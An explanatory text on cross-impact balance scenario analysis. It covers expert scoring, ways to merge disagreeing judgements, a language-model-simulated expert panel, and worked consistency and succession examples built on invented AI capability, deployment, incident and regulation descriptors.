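The matrix that Ross and Ross obtained from a language model shows how easy it is to break the rule. It scores low emissions as promoting low technology costs, because the simulated experts used emissions as a proxy for how much clean technology Germany had built and how much manufacturers had learned from building it. But the matrix also has a separate descriptor for the extent of renewables. If that descriptor is also scored as lowering costs, the learning effect is counted twice.

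A factor with few strong direct scores may still matter a great deal through its indirect influence. Analysts using other cross-impact methods often rank factors by adding up their direct influences, but *Stability of cross impact matrices* shows numerically that the ranking can change significantly when indirect influences are included.

### The workload

A matrix of N descriptors with s states each needs N(N−1)s² scores, which is 288 for nine yes-or-no descriptors and 1,890 for fifteen descriptors with three states each. At one minute per score, the first matrix would take nearly five hours to fill in and the second more than 31.

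Two of the rules above reduce the work. If every row sums to zero, the last score in each row follows from the others, which leaves N(N−1)s(s−1) scores to decide: 144 for the small matrix and 1,260 for the large one. If about half the pairs have no direct influence, as Weimer-Jehle estimates for a typical study, the screening question removes about half of the remaining scores. The large matrix then needs about 630 scores and 210 quick yes-or-no answers.

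Even a small matrix can be too much for volunteers. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, recruited experts on renewable energy through a post on X. People qualified if they had five years' experience or a publication in the field, or were a media contact for it. In two weeks 31 people qualified, but only 14 finished the survey, which covered seven two-state factors and therefore required 168 scores. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the time and mental effort put people off.

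Besides expert judgments, the Cascade Institute accepts literature reviews and the estimates of experienced analysts as sources for the scores. Thompson and colleagues started with 36 factors and used published statistical studies to find the seven that mattered most. Where studies disagreed about the strength of an influence, the team used the highest value.

### From AI capability to deployment

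The influence of AI capability on deployment looks like one of the easier influences to score. The Government Office for Science generally assumes in its 2030 scenarios that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. It adds that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is heavily restricted, or if organisational, legal, regulatory and cultural barriers persist.

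Its own scenarios fit the assumption loosely. Adoption is higher at medium capability than at low, but it is no higher in Take-Off, where capability is greatest, than at medium. In any case, these scores can't be evidence for the assumption, because the people who assigned them had already made it.

Comparing the two low-capability scenarios is more useful, because their descriptions of what AI can do are almost identical. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and slow-moving organisations hold adoption back. In Open Frontier, many companies compete, businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, and adoption is two points higher. An expert who finds both scenarios plausible must also think that factors other than capability can greatly affect adoption.

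Real data are consistent with the assumption, but they don't determine the score. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Over roughly the same period, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete rose from minutes to hours. Better models probably attracted some of the new users, and so did publicity and free access. The number of users is also the wrong measure for this descriptor. Even the lowest point on the office's adoption scale involves widespread use. The highest point differs in how far AI has spread beyond certain tasks and sectors and how much people let it do unsupervised. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes adds to the user count without affecting either.

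Suppose adoption has two states, "patchy" and "embedded", based on the ends of that scale, and three careful experts score how capability influences adoption by 2030. Their scores for "embedded" are invented for illustration, and each score for "patchy" is the same number with the opposite sign.

| AI capability | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of tasks | −3 | −1 | −2 |
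| Matches most people at most tasks | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all tasks | +3 | +1 | +1 |

Expert A believes that errors are the main obstacle, and that reliable systems will spread fast because firms would hand over more work if they didn't have to check it. Expert B believes the main obstacles are liability law and the habits of large organisations, which better models do little to change. Expert C focuses on timing. In Take-Off, AI reaches the highest level only in 2029, which leaves about a year to install it, whereas merely competent systems could arrive earlier and have longer to spread.

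Some of this disagreement can be resolved. Expert C noticed that the question doesn't specify when the capability arrives, so the analyst can add that. If the matrix has a descriptor for regulation, Expert B should leave liability law out of this score, which might then be higher. Similarly, an expert who would score the bottom row negatively because governments would restrict access to such systems should leave that effect out, since it acts through regulation or access.

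A and B still disagree about whether errors or habits limit deployment more. Both can point to examples, but nobody has direct evidence for the bottom row, because such systems don't exist yet.

### When experts disagree

Weimer-Jehle's book on the method covers five ways to handle disagreement between experts: deciding by a fixed rule, adding their matrices together, running a Delphi survey, evaluating each matrix separately, and evaluating the matrices as a group. Before using any of these, it helps to find out why the experts differ, as with A, B and C, because if one of them misread a question, averaging the scores would hide an error that needs correcting.

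Merging the scores is the simplest option. The medians of the three rows above are −2, +1 and +1. They imply that progress from matching most people to outperforming experts makes no difference to adoption, which none of the three experts believes. When experts disagree about the direction of an influence, merging their scores can remove the influence from the result. If half of them think strict rules discourage deployment (−2) and half think they reassure buyers (+2), the average is 0, the same score as no influence.

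A scenario that is consistent in every expert's matrix is also consistent in the averaged matrix. This is because the program only adds scores, so each state's total in the averaged matrix is the average of its totals in the individual ones. But averaging can also make a scenario consistent when it is inconsistent in every expert's matrix. Suppose two experts assess a scenario with widespread deployment and light rules. In the first expert's matrix, widespread deployment scores two points below its alternative, and light rules score four points above theirs. In the second expert's matrix, the two margins are swapped. Both experts' matrices make the scenario inconsistent, but in the averaged matrix each state scores one point above its alternative, so the scenario passes.

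Medians lack even this guarantee. Suppose three factors influence deployment, and each of three experts gives a different factor +3 and the other two −1. Every expert's total is +1, which favours widespread deployment. But the median score for each factor is −1, so the total in the merged matrix is −3, which counts against it.

Thompson and colleagues chose the median because extreme answers affect it less than they affect the mean. In their merged matrix, the high state of every factor promotes the high state of every other. The matrix has two consistent scenarios, one with everything high and one with everything low. They concede that this result may be predictable. The individual answers may have contained more interesting futures, but readers can't tell from a single number per score.

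Keeping a separate matrix for each expert preserves these differences. The analyst runs the program on each matrix and counts how many matrices each scenario is consistent in. A scenario that is consistent in 12 of 14 depends little on which expert is right. When a scenario is consistent in only two, the analyst can trace it to those two experts' scores and their reasons for them.

But every expert then has to fill in the whole matrix, including the parts they know little about. A specialist in export controls would have to score how AI capability affects hospital staffing. If each expert scores only their own field, no one produces a complete matrix to compare with the others. The analyst could instead test every combination of disputed scores, but ten disputed scores with two candidate values each make 1,024 matrices. Many of these would mix views that no single person would hold at the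 same time.

Discussion can improve experts' scores, because they hear each other's reasons and can change their minds. But they may also agree out of deference or fatigue. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) lists forced consensus among the group biases that distort decisions. It recommends methods such as Delphi and the IDEA protocol, in which people make private estimates, discuss them and then privately estimate again. In CIB, a group could do this only for the few scores with the widest spread.

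### A language model as the panel

Experts simulated by a language model don't get tired. Ross and Ross used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The five covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. Their instructions were to be argumentative and not to agree too quickly. For each item, every expert gave a position and reasons, the group debated, and the model noted any dissent before recording a single agreed answer.

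The panel also agreed on a confidence code from 1 to 5 for every score. The program converted each code into a standard deviation, from 0.2 points at a confidence of 5 to 1.5 points at a confidence of 1. The standard deviation grows by half between 2025 and 2050. If a score is +2 with the lowest confidence and the draws follow a normal distribution, about one draw in eleven is negative in 2025, and nearly one in five in 2050.

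The program made 10,000 runs, each using scores drawn from these ranges plus random shocks to produce a pathway from 2025 to 2050. The model then played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, who chose one pathway from a shortlist of four. In the chosen pathway, Germany approaches net zero with little hydrogen, and climate policy tightens only in 2045. The stakeholders had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so their choice is not evidence that Germany will do so. Finally, the model played three modelling specialists, who turned the chosen pathway into numbers such as carbon prices.

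Ross and Ross estimate that the procedure takes days instead of months and that an additional simulated panel costs almost nothing. It also leaves a far better record than most workshops. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, and a reader who doubts a score can look up the argument for it. For example, the panel gave emissions a lopsided influence on policy because it found better evidence that governments tighten policy after poor results than that they relax it after good ones. Reading all the transcripts would take about 17 hours at 250 words a minute, so most people will check only a sample.

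Ross and Ross did not compare the scores with those of human experts, so we don't know how good they are. The 10,000 runs don't solve this. With that many runs, the share of pathways that end in a given state has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, but this measures only how well the runs represent the matrix. All the runs start from the scores of the same simulated workshop, so if the model is too optimistic about technology throughout, small random changes to individual scores won't reveal it. The confidence codes come from the same model, so if it is overconfident, the spread will also be too narrow.

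The five experts are not independent either. Human panels are useful partly because their members make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If five experts' errors have a correlation of r, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging 5/(1+4r) independent experts would, or about 1.2 experts when r is 0.8. Characters played by one model draw on the same training, so their errors are probably strongly correlated, even when they argue. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which should help, though these models learn from much of the same text.

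Their protocol also ends every debate in a consensus. They criticise human workshops for rarely documenting dissent, and their own transcripts do this better, but each cell of the matrix still gets only one score. A confidence code of 2 could mean that all five experts were unsure, or that two of them were certain of opposite views.

A proper test would give human experts and the model the same descriptors and states, have them score the matrix separately, and compare both the scores and the resulting scenarios. Repeating the simulated workshop would show how much the model's scores vary by chance, although consistent scores could still be wrong.

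### When the subject is AI itself

A simulated panel on AI would also be limited by the model's training cutoff, since a picture of AI that is a year old can be badly out of date. Ross and Ross's protocol gives the panel a shared briefing, which analysts can use to supply recent evidence, but whoever writes the briefing then influences the scores.

The model also comes from a company with a stake in the answers. Ross and Ross used a Google model, and one of them works at Google, but this hardly matters when the topic is German power grids. On a panel about AI, a developer's model would score how regulation affects developers and whether the public can trust their products. Many human experts on AI work for the same companies, but an organiser can invite people from rival firms, universities and regulators and publish their interests. It is much harder to find out how a company's training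 has shaped its model's answers about regulation.

Models' training data probably also contains a lot of speculation about AI, including published scenarios. If a simulated panel scored capability as a strong positive influence on deployment, it might be repeating the Government Office for Science's assumption, so the agreement would not be independent support for that assumption.

Some of the scores could be tested against events. Analysts could take capability levels that AI has already reached, use a model whose training ended before then to score their influence on deployment, and compare the scores with what happened. But neither people nor models can draw on experience to score the influence of systems that outperform experts at virtually everything, and those rows of the matrix may matter most in scenarios of advanced AI.

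## A worked AI example of finding consistent scenarios

Once the experts have filled in the matrix, finding the consistent scenarios takes only arithmetic. Four descriptors are enough to show how it works, including the case in which no scenario is consistent.

### The test

Weimer-Jehle calls the total that a state receives from the other descriptors in a given scenario its *impact score*. Let zᵢ be the state of descriptor i in the scenario, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be the score that it gives to state l of descriptor j. The impact score of state l is then

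θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

The impact scores of all of a descriptor's states form its impact balance. A scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor j and every state l,

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

Ties are allowed. The condition resembles a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own move. In Weimer-Jehle's example of the five acquaintances, only two scenarios are consistent. In one, nobody cares about the proposal. In the other, Nancy and Max approve of it and the other three reject it.

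A descriptor's *consistency margin* is its chosen state's score minus the best alternative's:

γⱼ = θⱼ(zⱼ) − max θⱼ(l), where l is any state other than zⱼ

The scenario's margin is the smallest of these, because one inconsistent descriptor makes the whole scenario inconsistent. The scenario fails if its margin is negative and passes on a tie if its margin is zero.

### Four descriptors and twelve judgements

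The example has four descriptors with two states each: progress in AI capability is fast or slow, deployment is wide or narrow, serious incidents are frequent or rare, and regulation is strict or light. The scores are invented for illustration, and neither they nor the results are findings about AI. Each row of the table shows how one state influences the states listed across the top.

| | Fast progress | Wide deployment | Frequent incidents | Strict regulation |
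|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | – | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| **Wide deployment** | +1 | – | +3 | 0 |
| **Frequent incidents** | 0 | −1 | – | +1 |
| **Strict regulation** | −2 | −2 | −1 | – |

The example assumes that better systems attract users, who bring in money for further progress. More use leads to more incidents, which put off some customers and prompt regulators to act. Strict rules slow progress and deployment and directly prevent some incidents.

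Opposite states have equal and opposite effects here, so slow progress gives wide deployment −2 and narrow deployment +2. The twelve numbers in the table therefore determine all 48 scores in the matrix. Experts should be wary of this shortcut, and it affects the results, as described below.

With c, d, i and r for capability, deployment, incidents and regulation, each equal to +1 for the state in the table and −1 for its opposite, the impact scores are:

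- fast progress: d − 2r
- wide deployment: 2c − i − 2r
- frequent incidents: c + 3d − r
- strict regulation: i

The opposite state always has the same score with the sign reversed. A state that scores +3 is therefore 6 points above its alternative, which scores −3.

Consider a scenario with fast progress, wide deployment, frequent incidents and light regulation.

| State in the scenario | Scores received | Total | Alternative's total | Margin |
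|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | +1 from deployment, +2 from regulation | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Wide deployment | +2 from capability, −1 from incidents, +2 from regulation | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Frequent incidents | +1 from capability, +3 from deployment, +1 from regulation | +5 | −5 | 10 |
| Light regulation | −1 from incidents | −1 | +1 | −2 |

For three descriptors, the chosen state scores clearly higher than its alternatives. But frequent incidents promote strict regulation, and no entry in the matrix promotes light regulation. The scenario's margin is −2, so it is inconsistent.

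### Why all sixteen scenarios fail

The other fifteen fail too. Only incidents influence regulation, so a consistent scenario must combine frequent incidents with strict regulation or rare incidents with light regulation.

Suppose incidents are frequent and regulation is strict. Strict regulation holds back progress by 2 points and deployment can offset only 1, so progress must be slow. Slow progress, frequent incidents and strict regulation all count against wide deployment, so deployment must be narrow. But narrow deployment, slow progress and strict regulation all favour rare incidents, which contradicts the starting assumption. If incidents are rare and regulation is light, every sign is reversed, so progress must be fast, deployment wide and incidents frequent, which again contradicts the starting assumption.

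### A cycle of six scenarios

*Succession* shows how inconsistent scenarios change. In the usual version, the program moves every out-of-place descriptor to its highest-scoring state at once, then recalculates the impact scores. These moves often put other descriptors out of place, so the program repeats the procedure until the scenario stops changing or an earlier one comes back.

The matrix above leads to this cycle:

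| Step | Progress | Deployment | Incidents | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boom | fast | wide | rare | light |
| 2. Incidents | fast | wide | frequent | light |
| 3. Regulation | fast | wide | frequent | strict |
| 4. Retreat | slow | narrow | frequent | strict |
| 5. Calm | slow | narrow | rare | strict |
| 6. Relaxation | slow | narrow | rare | light |

A boom under light rules leads to incidents, which lead to strict rules. Progress then slows and firms withdraw their systems. Once incidents become rare, regulators see less need for the rules and relax them, and the next boom begins.

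Two of the turns are close. At step 3, fast progress still gives wide deployment +2, but strict rules cancel this and the incidents bring the total to −1. At step 6, light rules cancel the effect of slow progress, and the lack of incidents brings the total to +1.

Six of the sixteen scenarios belong to the cycle, and the other ten reach it in at most four steps. An *attractor* is a consistent scenario or a cycle in which succession ends. Its *weight* is the number of starting scenarios that lead to it, including its own members. The cycle is this matrix's only attractor, so its weight is 16.

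### One more judgement

Suppose an expert objects to one of the zeros. She argues that once AI is in wide use, many businesses would lose money under strict rules and would lobby against them. She changes the score for the influence of wide deployment on strict regulation from 0 to −2, so the impact score of strict regulation changes from i to i − 2d. The other eleven judgements stay the same.

Exactly two scenarios are now consistent. The first, from the worked test, has fast progress, wide deployment, frequent incidents and light regulation. Frequent incidents still lower the score for light regulation by 1 point, but businesses that depend on AI raise it by 2. The second has slow progress, narrow deployment, rare incidents and strict regulation. In this scenario, strict rules keep the number of firms with a stake in relaxing them small.

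Both scenarios have margins of 6 for capability, 6 for deployment, 10 for incidents and 2 for regulation. Because regulation has the smallest margin, the first scenario is only as convincing as the claim that commercial pressure keeps outweighing public alarm. Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the test without being fully coherent as a narrative. Anyone writing up the first scenario would have to explain why frequent serious incidents never change the politics.

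The result changes if the experts think incidents influence regulators more strongly than the +1 in the matrix. At +2, regulation is tied in both scenarios, so both still pass, but with a margin of zero. At +3, both fail and the six-step cycle returns.

The sign of the new score matters even more. Another expert might argue that wide deployment makes voters demand protection, and so score the effect +2 instead of −2. The matrix then has no consistent scenario. Both experts have a reasonable case, and which score is used determines whether the model settles or keeps cycling. Averaging their scores gives 0, which restores the original matrix, and that has no consistent scenario either.

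### Ties in a large matrix

Narrow margins also occur in real studies. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) used CIB to describe the state of the world in 2040. Its 11 descriptors, including world order, energy and health, have 45 states in total. These combine into 4.05 million scenarios, of which 11 are consistent.

Nine of the 11 consistent scenarios have a margin of zero. The team calls this group "Illiberal Decline", and all nine involve poverty, inequality and violence. Another scenario, in which society collapses, has a margin of 1. The only good scenario, with strong democracy and low inequality, has a margin of 2.

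The nine consistent scenarios are variants of only four configurations. Two scenarios differ only in how far the climate warms, and so do another two. Two more differ only in the type of government, and the remaining three only in the type of conflict. When two consistent scenarios differ in a single descriptor, its two states must have tied scores, because its impact balance depends only on the other descriptors, which are the same in both scenarios. The matrix therefore does not determine one descriptor in each configuration. Changing the right score by one point would break a tie and remove at least one of the nine scenarios.

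Homer-Dixon and colleagues also used succession. The published weights of the 11 scenarios add up to 3,590,253, so about 460,000 starting scenarios, or 11 per cent, don't reach any of them. These presumably end in cycles, which the list of consistent scenarios leaves out.

Succession doesn't always move a scenario to its closest consistent one, although it has been described that way. One exception occurs in the invented matrix with the extra judgement included, starting from fast capability progress, wide deployment, frequent incidents and strict regulation. Relaxing regulation alone would make this scenario consistent. But capability and deployment are also inconsistent at the start, so succession changes all three together, enters a cycle and never reaches the neighbouring consistent scenario.

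### Changes to the scores that have no effect

Raising the influence of incidents on regulation from 1 to 3 removes both consistent scenarios from the revised matrix. The same change has no effect on the results of the original matrix. Weimer-Jehle proves four rules about changes that leave the results the same, and one of them explains why. The four include the rule that adding the same number to every score in a row has no effect.

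Another rule allows the analyst to multiply all the influences on one descriptor by the same positive number. This multiplies all the totals in its impact balance by that number, so the highest one stays the highest. In the original matrix, incidents are the only influence on regulation, so raising the strength of that influence from 1 to 3 triples everything regulation receives. In the revised matrix, deployment also influences regulation, so the same change triples only one of the two influences. A score therefore measures only how strong an influence is compared with the other influences on the same descriptor.

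So experts need a common unit only for influences on the same descriptor. If a lawyer scores every influence on regulation and an engineer scores every influence on capability, it doesn't matter that one gives higher numbers.

It follows that multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number changes nothing either. Under the remaining rule, an analyst can add a number to all the scores that one descriptor gives to a particular state and subtract it from all the scores that another descriptor gives to the same state. Each descriptor is in exactly one state in any scenario, so both changes always enter that state's total and cancel.

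In the revised matrix, for example, strict regulation receives +1 from frequent incidents and −1 from rare ones, and −2 from wide deployment and +2 from narrow. Someone else might enter +2 and 0 for incidents, and −3 and +1 for deployment, with the signs reversed for light regulation. In this version, frequent incidents encourage strict regulation but rare ones have no effect on it, and wide deployment hinders it more than narrow deployment helps it. Frequent incidents with wide deployment still give a total of −1, and the totals for the other three combinations are also unchanged. The two accounts of the politics therefore produce the same scenarios, so the results can't show which account is right.

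None of these rules allows the scale to be stretched unevenly. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) points out that the scores are ordinal, meaning that 3 is stronger than 2 and 2 is stronger than 1, but nobody has established by how much. CIB adds them up as if the steps were equal. Two influences of +2 therefore outweigh one of −3, but they would not if a "strong" influence, scored as 3, were really worth 5.

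Analysts may also use the numbers to express their confidence that an influence exists, rather than its strength. In the matrix of Homer-Dixon and colleagues, a 3 means high confidence. A zero can mean little influence, influences that cancel out, or too much uncertainty to judge.

The invented matrices happen not to have this problem. If 1, 2 and 3 are replaced by any other three positive numbers in increasing order, the original matrix still has no consistent scenario and the revised one still has the same two. An analyst can check a real matrix by recoding the scale, say as 1, 2 and 4, and seeing which scenarios remain consistent.

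### Mirror images

The revised matrix has two consistent scenarios, a reckless boom and a cautious standstill, which are exact opposites and have identical margins. This symmetry comes from the shortcut of giving opposite states equal and opposite effects, so it is not a discovery about AI policy.

Weimer-Jehle proves that if reversing the states of both the source and the target descriptor leaves every score unchanged, the mirror image of any consistent scenario is also consistent. When at least one descriptor has an even number of states, no scenario can be its own mirror image, so the number of consistent scenarios must be even. A matrix of yes-or-no descriptors scored in this way can therefore have zero, two or four consistent scenarios, but never exactly one, whatever the experts believe. In the five-acquaintances example, Nancy's lopsided reaction to Helen is enough to rule out the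 mirror image of the scenario in which Nancy and Max approve.

Lopsided scores can change the AI example just as much. For example, the original matrix could still have frequent incidents favour strict regulation by +1 but give rare incidents no influence on regulation.

The matrix then has only one consistent scenario, with slow progress, narrow deployment, rare incidents and strict regulation. This is the "calm" step of the cycle. Regulation is now tied, with a margin of zero, because nothing favours either relaxing the rules or keeping them. If the program leaves tied descriptors unchanged, succession ends at this scenario from every starting point. The cycle therefore depended on the assumption that calm makes regulators relax the rules as surely as incidents make them tighten the rules. An expert who filled in the second half of that row by reversing the signs might never have considered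 this assumption.

With the same change, the revised matrix keeps both of its consistent scenarios, but they are no longer equally secure. Regulation's margin stays at 2 in the boom and rises to 4 in the standstill.

Influences that reinforce one another can produce an all-high and an all-low scenario even if the experts scored each state separately, so a pair of opposite scenarios isn't always an artefact. But if the experts derived one half of the matrix from the other, the second scenario is not additional evidence.

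### Other ways of updating

So far, every descriptor that was out of place has moved at the same time. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for succession:

- **Global:** all the descriptors that are out of place move to their highest-scoring states. This is the usual rule.
- **Incremental:** they all move, but only to a neighbouring state. Regulation can't jump from "none" to "strict" without passing through "moderate".
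- **Local:** only the descriptor that is furthest out of place moves, on the idea that the strongest pressure has the quickest effect.
- **Adiabatic:** the analyst ranks the descriptors from fastest to slowest, and only the first one that is out of place moves.

All four rules lead to the same consistent scenarios, because no rule changes any descriptor in a consistent scenario. They can give different cycles and weights. The table compares them for the original matrix and for the revised one, in which deployment hinders regulation. With two states per descriptor, the global and incremental rules are identical. Under the local rule, descriptors that are equally inconsistent change together. The adiabatic order is incidents, deployment, capability, regulation.

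| Rule | Original matrix | Revised matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Global or incremental | one six-step cycle (weight 16) | two consistent scenarios (weight 3 each) and two three-step cycles (5 each) |
| Local | the same six-step cycle (16) | two consistent scenarios (8 each) |
| Adiabatic | two four-step cycles (8 each) | two consistent scenarios (4 each) and two four-step cycles (4 each) |

In the revised matrix, most starting scenarios lead to neither consistent scenario under the global rule, while all of them lead to one under the local rule. The three-step cycles occur because the global rule changes every descriptor at once. In one cycle, deployment is narrow and regulation is light. Narrow deployment gives regulators room to tighten the rules, and light rules give firms room to expand. Both changes happen in the same step, producing wide deployment under strict rules, which don't fit together.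 If either descriptor changed first, the other could stay as it was.

The adiabatic rule also produces an odd result. In one of the original matrix's four-step cycles, capability progress stays fast and regulation stays strict, while deployment and incidents keep changing in response to each other. Strict regulation should slow capability progress. But at every step either incidents or deployment is inconsistent, and both come earlier in the order, so the rule never updates capability progress. In reality, research would slow eventually, even if companies withdrew their products sooner.

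Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld make a similar objection to global succession. They argue that because every descriptor has the same response time, the procedure, not the influences, determines the order in which the descriptors appear to move. They add that a unit of time in a CIB model doesn't correspond to a year or any other calendar period. The six steps of the AI cycle therefore don't represent six years, and whether they can be read as a history depends on evidence about how quickly each factor reacts.

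Analysts use different rules. Ross and Ross describe the global one as standard, while Ross applied the local rule to their German energy data in his study of disruptions. The choice matters most when analysts also use succession to find consistent scenarios. Ross considered it infeasible to test all 14.3 million combinations of the German matrix, so he used the first consistent scenario that succession reached. This method can easily miss a scenario that few starting points lead to. Testing every combination avoids the problem, and 14.3 million is only about three and a half times the number in the study by Homer-Dixon and colleagues.

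The proof that multiplying all the influences on one descriptor leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged does not extend to the route taken under the local rule. The multiplication can change which descriptor is furthest out of place, and therefore which one moves first. In the revised matrix, the scenario with fast progress, wide deployment, frequent incidents and strict regulation leads to the standstill under this rule. If the analyst doubles every influence on regulation, regulation moves first and the same scenario leads to the boom.

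### When no scenario is consistent

When a large matrix yields no consistent scenarios, it is worth checking for a mistake, since one reversed sign can be enough to cause this. The experts may also have described a system that doesn't settle. Weimer-Jehle stresses in his book that the scenarios express the relationships in the matrix, regardless of what the user hoped to get.

Two special cases show what determines whether a matrix has a consistent scenario. In the first, any two states influence each other equally. Weimer-Jehle proves that such a matrix always has a consistent scenario. If a descriptor that is out of place is moved to a state that scores, say, 3 points higher, its own score rises by 3. Because influence is mutual, the scores it gives the other chosen states also rise by 3 in total, so the sum of the scores that all the chosen states receive rises by 6. Every such move raises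 this sum, so no scenario can recur. The number of scenarios is finite, so the process must stop at a consistent one, where no descriptor is out of place.

In the second case, influences are equal and opposite, so if one state promotes another, the other hinders the first by the same amount. Such a matrix has at most one consistent scenario with a positive margin, and typically has none.

Most real matrices contain both kinds of relationship. In the AI example, frequent incidents favour strict regulation by 1 point and strict regulation hinders frequent incidents by 1 point, which is a relationship of the second kind. The expert who said that wide deployment hinders strict regulation by 2 points added one of the first kind, because strict regulation already hindered wide deployment by 2. When two factors hinder each other, either can prevail, which is why the revised matrix has two consistent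 scenarios.

If there are no consistent scenarios, succession can't stop, and because the number of scenarios is finite, it must eventually repeat one. As long as the program breaks ties in a fixed way, succession then cycles under any of the four rules. The lack of a stable future therefore follows from the matrix alone, but the length and order of the cycle also depend on the rule.

One response is to relax the test. Because the scores are uncertain, Weimer-Jehle's book includes a threshold below which an inconsistency doesn't count as significant. If the analyst tolerates a shortfall of 2 points in the original AI matrix, four scenarios pass: steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the cycle. They look varied and usable, but a planner who received them as four alternative futures wouldn't learn that, according to the same experts' scores, each one contains influences that would change it.

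A better first step is to go through the loop with the experts and ask whether they stand by each link. In the AI example, the cycle depends on two judgments: that incidents promote strict rules at least as strongly as wide deployment obstructs them, and that regulators relax the rules when nothing goes wrong. If the experts confirm both, someone testing a proposed AI law would want to know how it performs during a boom and during a retreat, and whether it would survive the relaxation in between.

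## When the effect of one factor depends on another

Cross-impact balance analysis adds up influences, so each state contributes the same score whatever else is true in the scenario. If strict rules add −2 to the score for wide deployment, they do so whether the system is a spelling checker or outperforms every expert. But in the surgery example, the effect of strict rules on doctors could depend on how reliable the tool was.

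The scoring procedure hides this problem. Experts score each effect as if they knew the state of only one descriptor, so an expert who thinks the effect depends on another descriptor cannot record that. She has to score the first case that comes to mind or take some average over the cases. Two experts who agree completely about AI can therefore give opposite scores if one pictures weak systems and the other powerful ones.

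Asking about combinations would remove the ambiguity, but it would take far too long. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, report that a typical study has 10 to 20 descriptors with two to four states each. At the bottom of that range, ten two-state descriptors need 360 scores. Scoring how every pair of descriptors jointly influences every other descriptor would add another 2,880. Fifteen three-state descriptors need 1,890 scores, and scoring the pairs would add 36,855. At a minute per score, those additional scores would take 614 hours.

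### Conditions that addition can express

Adding scores can handle some combinations of factors. Suppose governments sign an international agreement on AI only if there has been a serious incident and inspectors have a workable way to verify compliance. Weimer-Jehle gives a matrix for this kind of AND condition. The agreement scores +1 for each requirement that is met and −2 for each that isn't, and "no agreement" receives the opposite scores.

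| Serious incident | Workable verification | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +2 | −2 |
| yes | no | −1 | +1 |
| no | yes | −1 | +1 |
| no | no | −4 | +4 |

This works because a missing requirement counts for more than a met one. With +2 for a met requirement and −1 for a missing one, meeting either requirement would be enough. With +1 and −1, a scenario that meets only one requirement produces a tie, so the program accepts it both with an agreement and without one. An expert who fills in half the matrix by reversing signs will therefore lose the condition that both requirements must be met, without noticing.

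Other influences can also override it. If relaxed relations between the great powers give the agreement +2, an incident without verification totals +1, and governments sign an agreement that nobody can check. Verification would stay indispensable only if its absence counted −4, which is outside the usual scale. In general, the penalty has to exceed the highest total the other descriptors could give in the agreement's favour, so the analyst has to recheck it whenever the list of descriptors grows.

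### A reversal that addition cannot express

Suppose experts hold this view, again invented for illustration. Weak AI systems can do little harm, so strict rules are mostly paperwork and hold back deployment. Powerful systems can do great harm, so banks, hospitals and their insurers won't accept them unless a regulator has certified them. Strict rules therefore lead to wide deployment of powerful systems, and light rules lead to narrow deployment.

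Let f(capability) be the score that a level of capability gives to wide deployment minus the score it gives to narrow deployment, and let g(rules) be the same difference for the rules. Deployment is wide if the sum is positive and narrow if it is negative. The experts' view then requires that

- weak systems, light rules: f(weak) + g(light) > 0
- weak systems, strict rules: f(weak) + g(strict) < 0
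- powerful systems, strict rules: f(powerful) + g(strict) > 0
- powerful systems, light rules: f(powerful) + g(light) < 0

Adding the inequalities for the two cases of wide deployment gives f(weak) + f(powerful) + g(light) + g(strict) > 0. Adding those for the two cases of narrow deployment shows that the same sum is below zero. No set of scores can satisfy both conditions, even on a longer scale or one with finer steps.

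Allowing ties doesn't help, because all four sums must then be zero, which makes wide and narrow deployment equally acceptable in every case. Influences from other descriptors don't help either if those descriptors stay in the same states, because they add the same amount to all four cases. Splitting regulation into the cost of complying and the reassurance it gives buyers also fails if strict rules always bring both, because the two new descriptors still contribute a fixed total.

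Two yes-or-no factors can determine the state of a third in 16 ways. Adding their separate effects can represent 14 of these, all except the two in which one factor reverses the effect of the other. With three factors, addition can represent 104 of 256 patterns, and with four, only 1,882 of 65,536. Most of the missing patterns are so convoluted that no expert would propose them, so these shares overstate the problem.

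The method can usually handle an effect that weakens without reversing. For example, experts might judge that strict rules reduce wide deployment's lead over narrow deployment by 3 points when systems are weak, but by only 1 point when they are powerful, because buyers want powerful systems enough to put up with the paperwork. The table compares the leads these experts have in mind with the closest leads an additive matrix might produce.

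| Capability and rules | Lead the experts intend | Lead in an additive matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, light | +1 | +1 |
| Weak, strict | −2 | −2 |
| Powerful, light | +4 | +4 |
| Powerful, strict | +3 | +1 |

In every row, the same level of deployment scores highest in the matrix as in the experts' view, so the consistent scenarios are the same. Only the matrix's margin for powerful systems under strict rules is wrong. That could still matter if, say, a recession took another 2 points off wide deployment's lead, since narrow deployment would then score highest in the matrix even though the experts would still expect wide deployment.

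### The universality theorem

Weimer-Jehle argues that CIB can still represent such cases. He proves that for any problem with a finite number of states, some CIB matrix exactly reproduces its consistent scenarios, its cycles and the paths towards them. He concludes that adding up influences doesn't limit what the method can represent.

His proof uses two small matrices, the AND matrix above and one for NOT, in which each state of one descriptor promotes the opposite state of another. Any rule about yes-or-no factors can be written as a combination of ANDs and NOTs. An analyst can therefore build the rule from small matrices, using *auxiliary descriptors* to carry intermediate results between them. Weimer-Jehle states that a problem may not fit into a matrix with the original number of descriptors and states.

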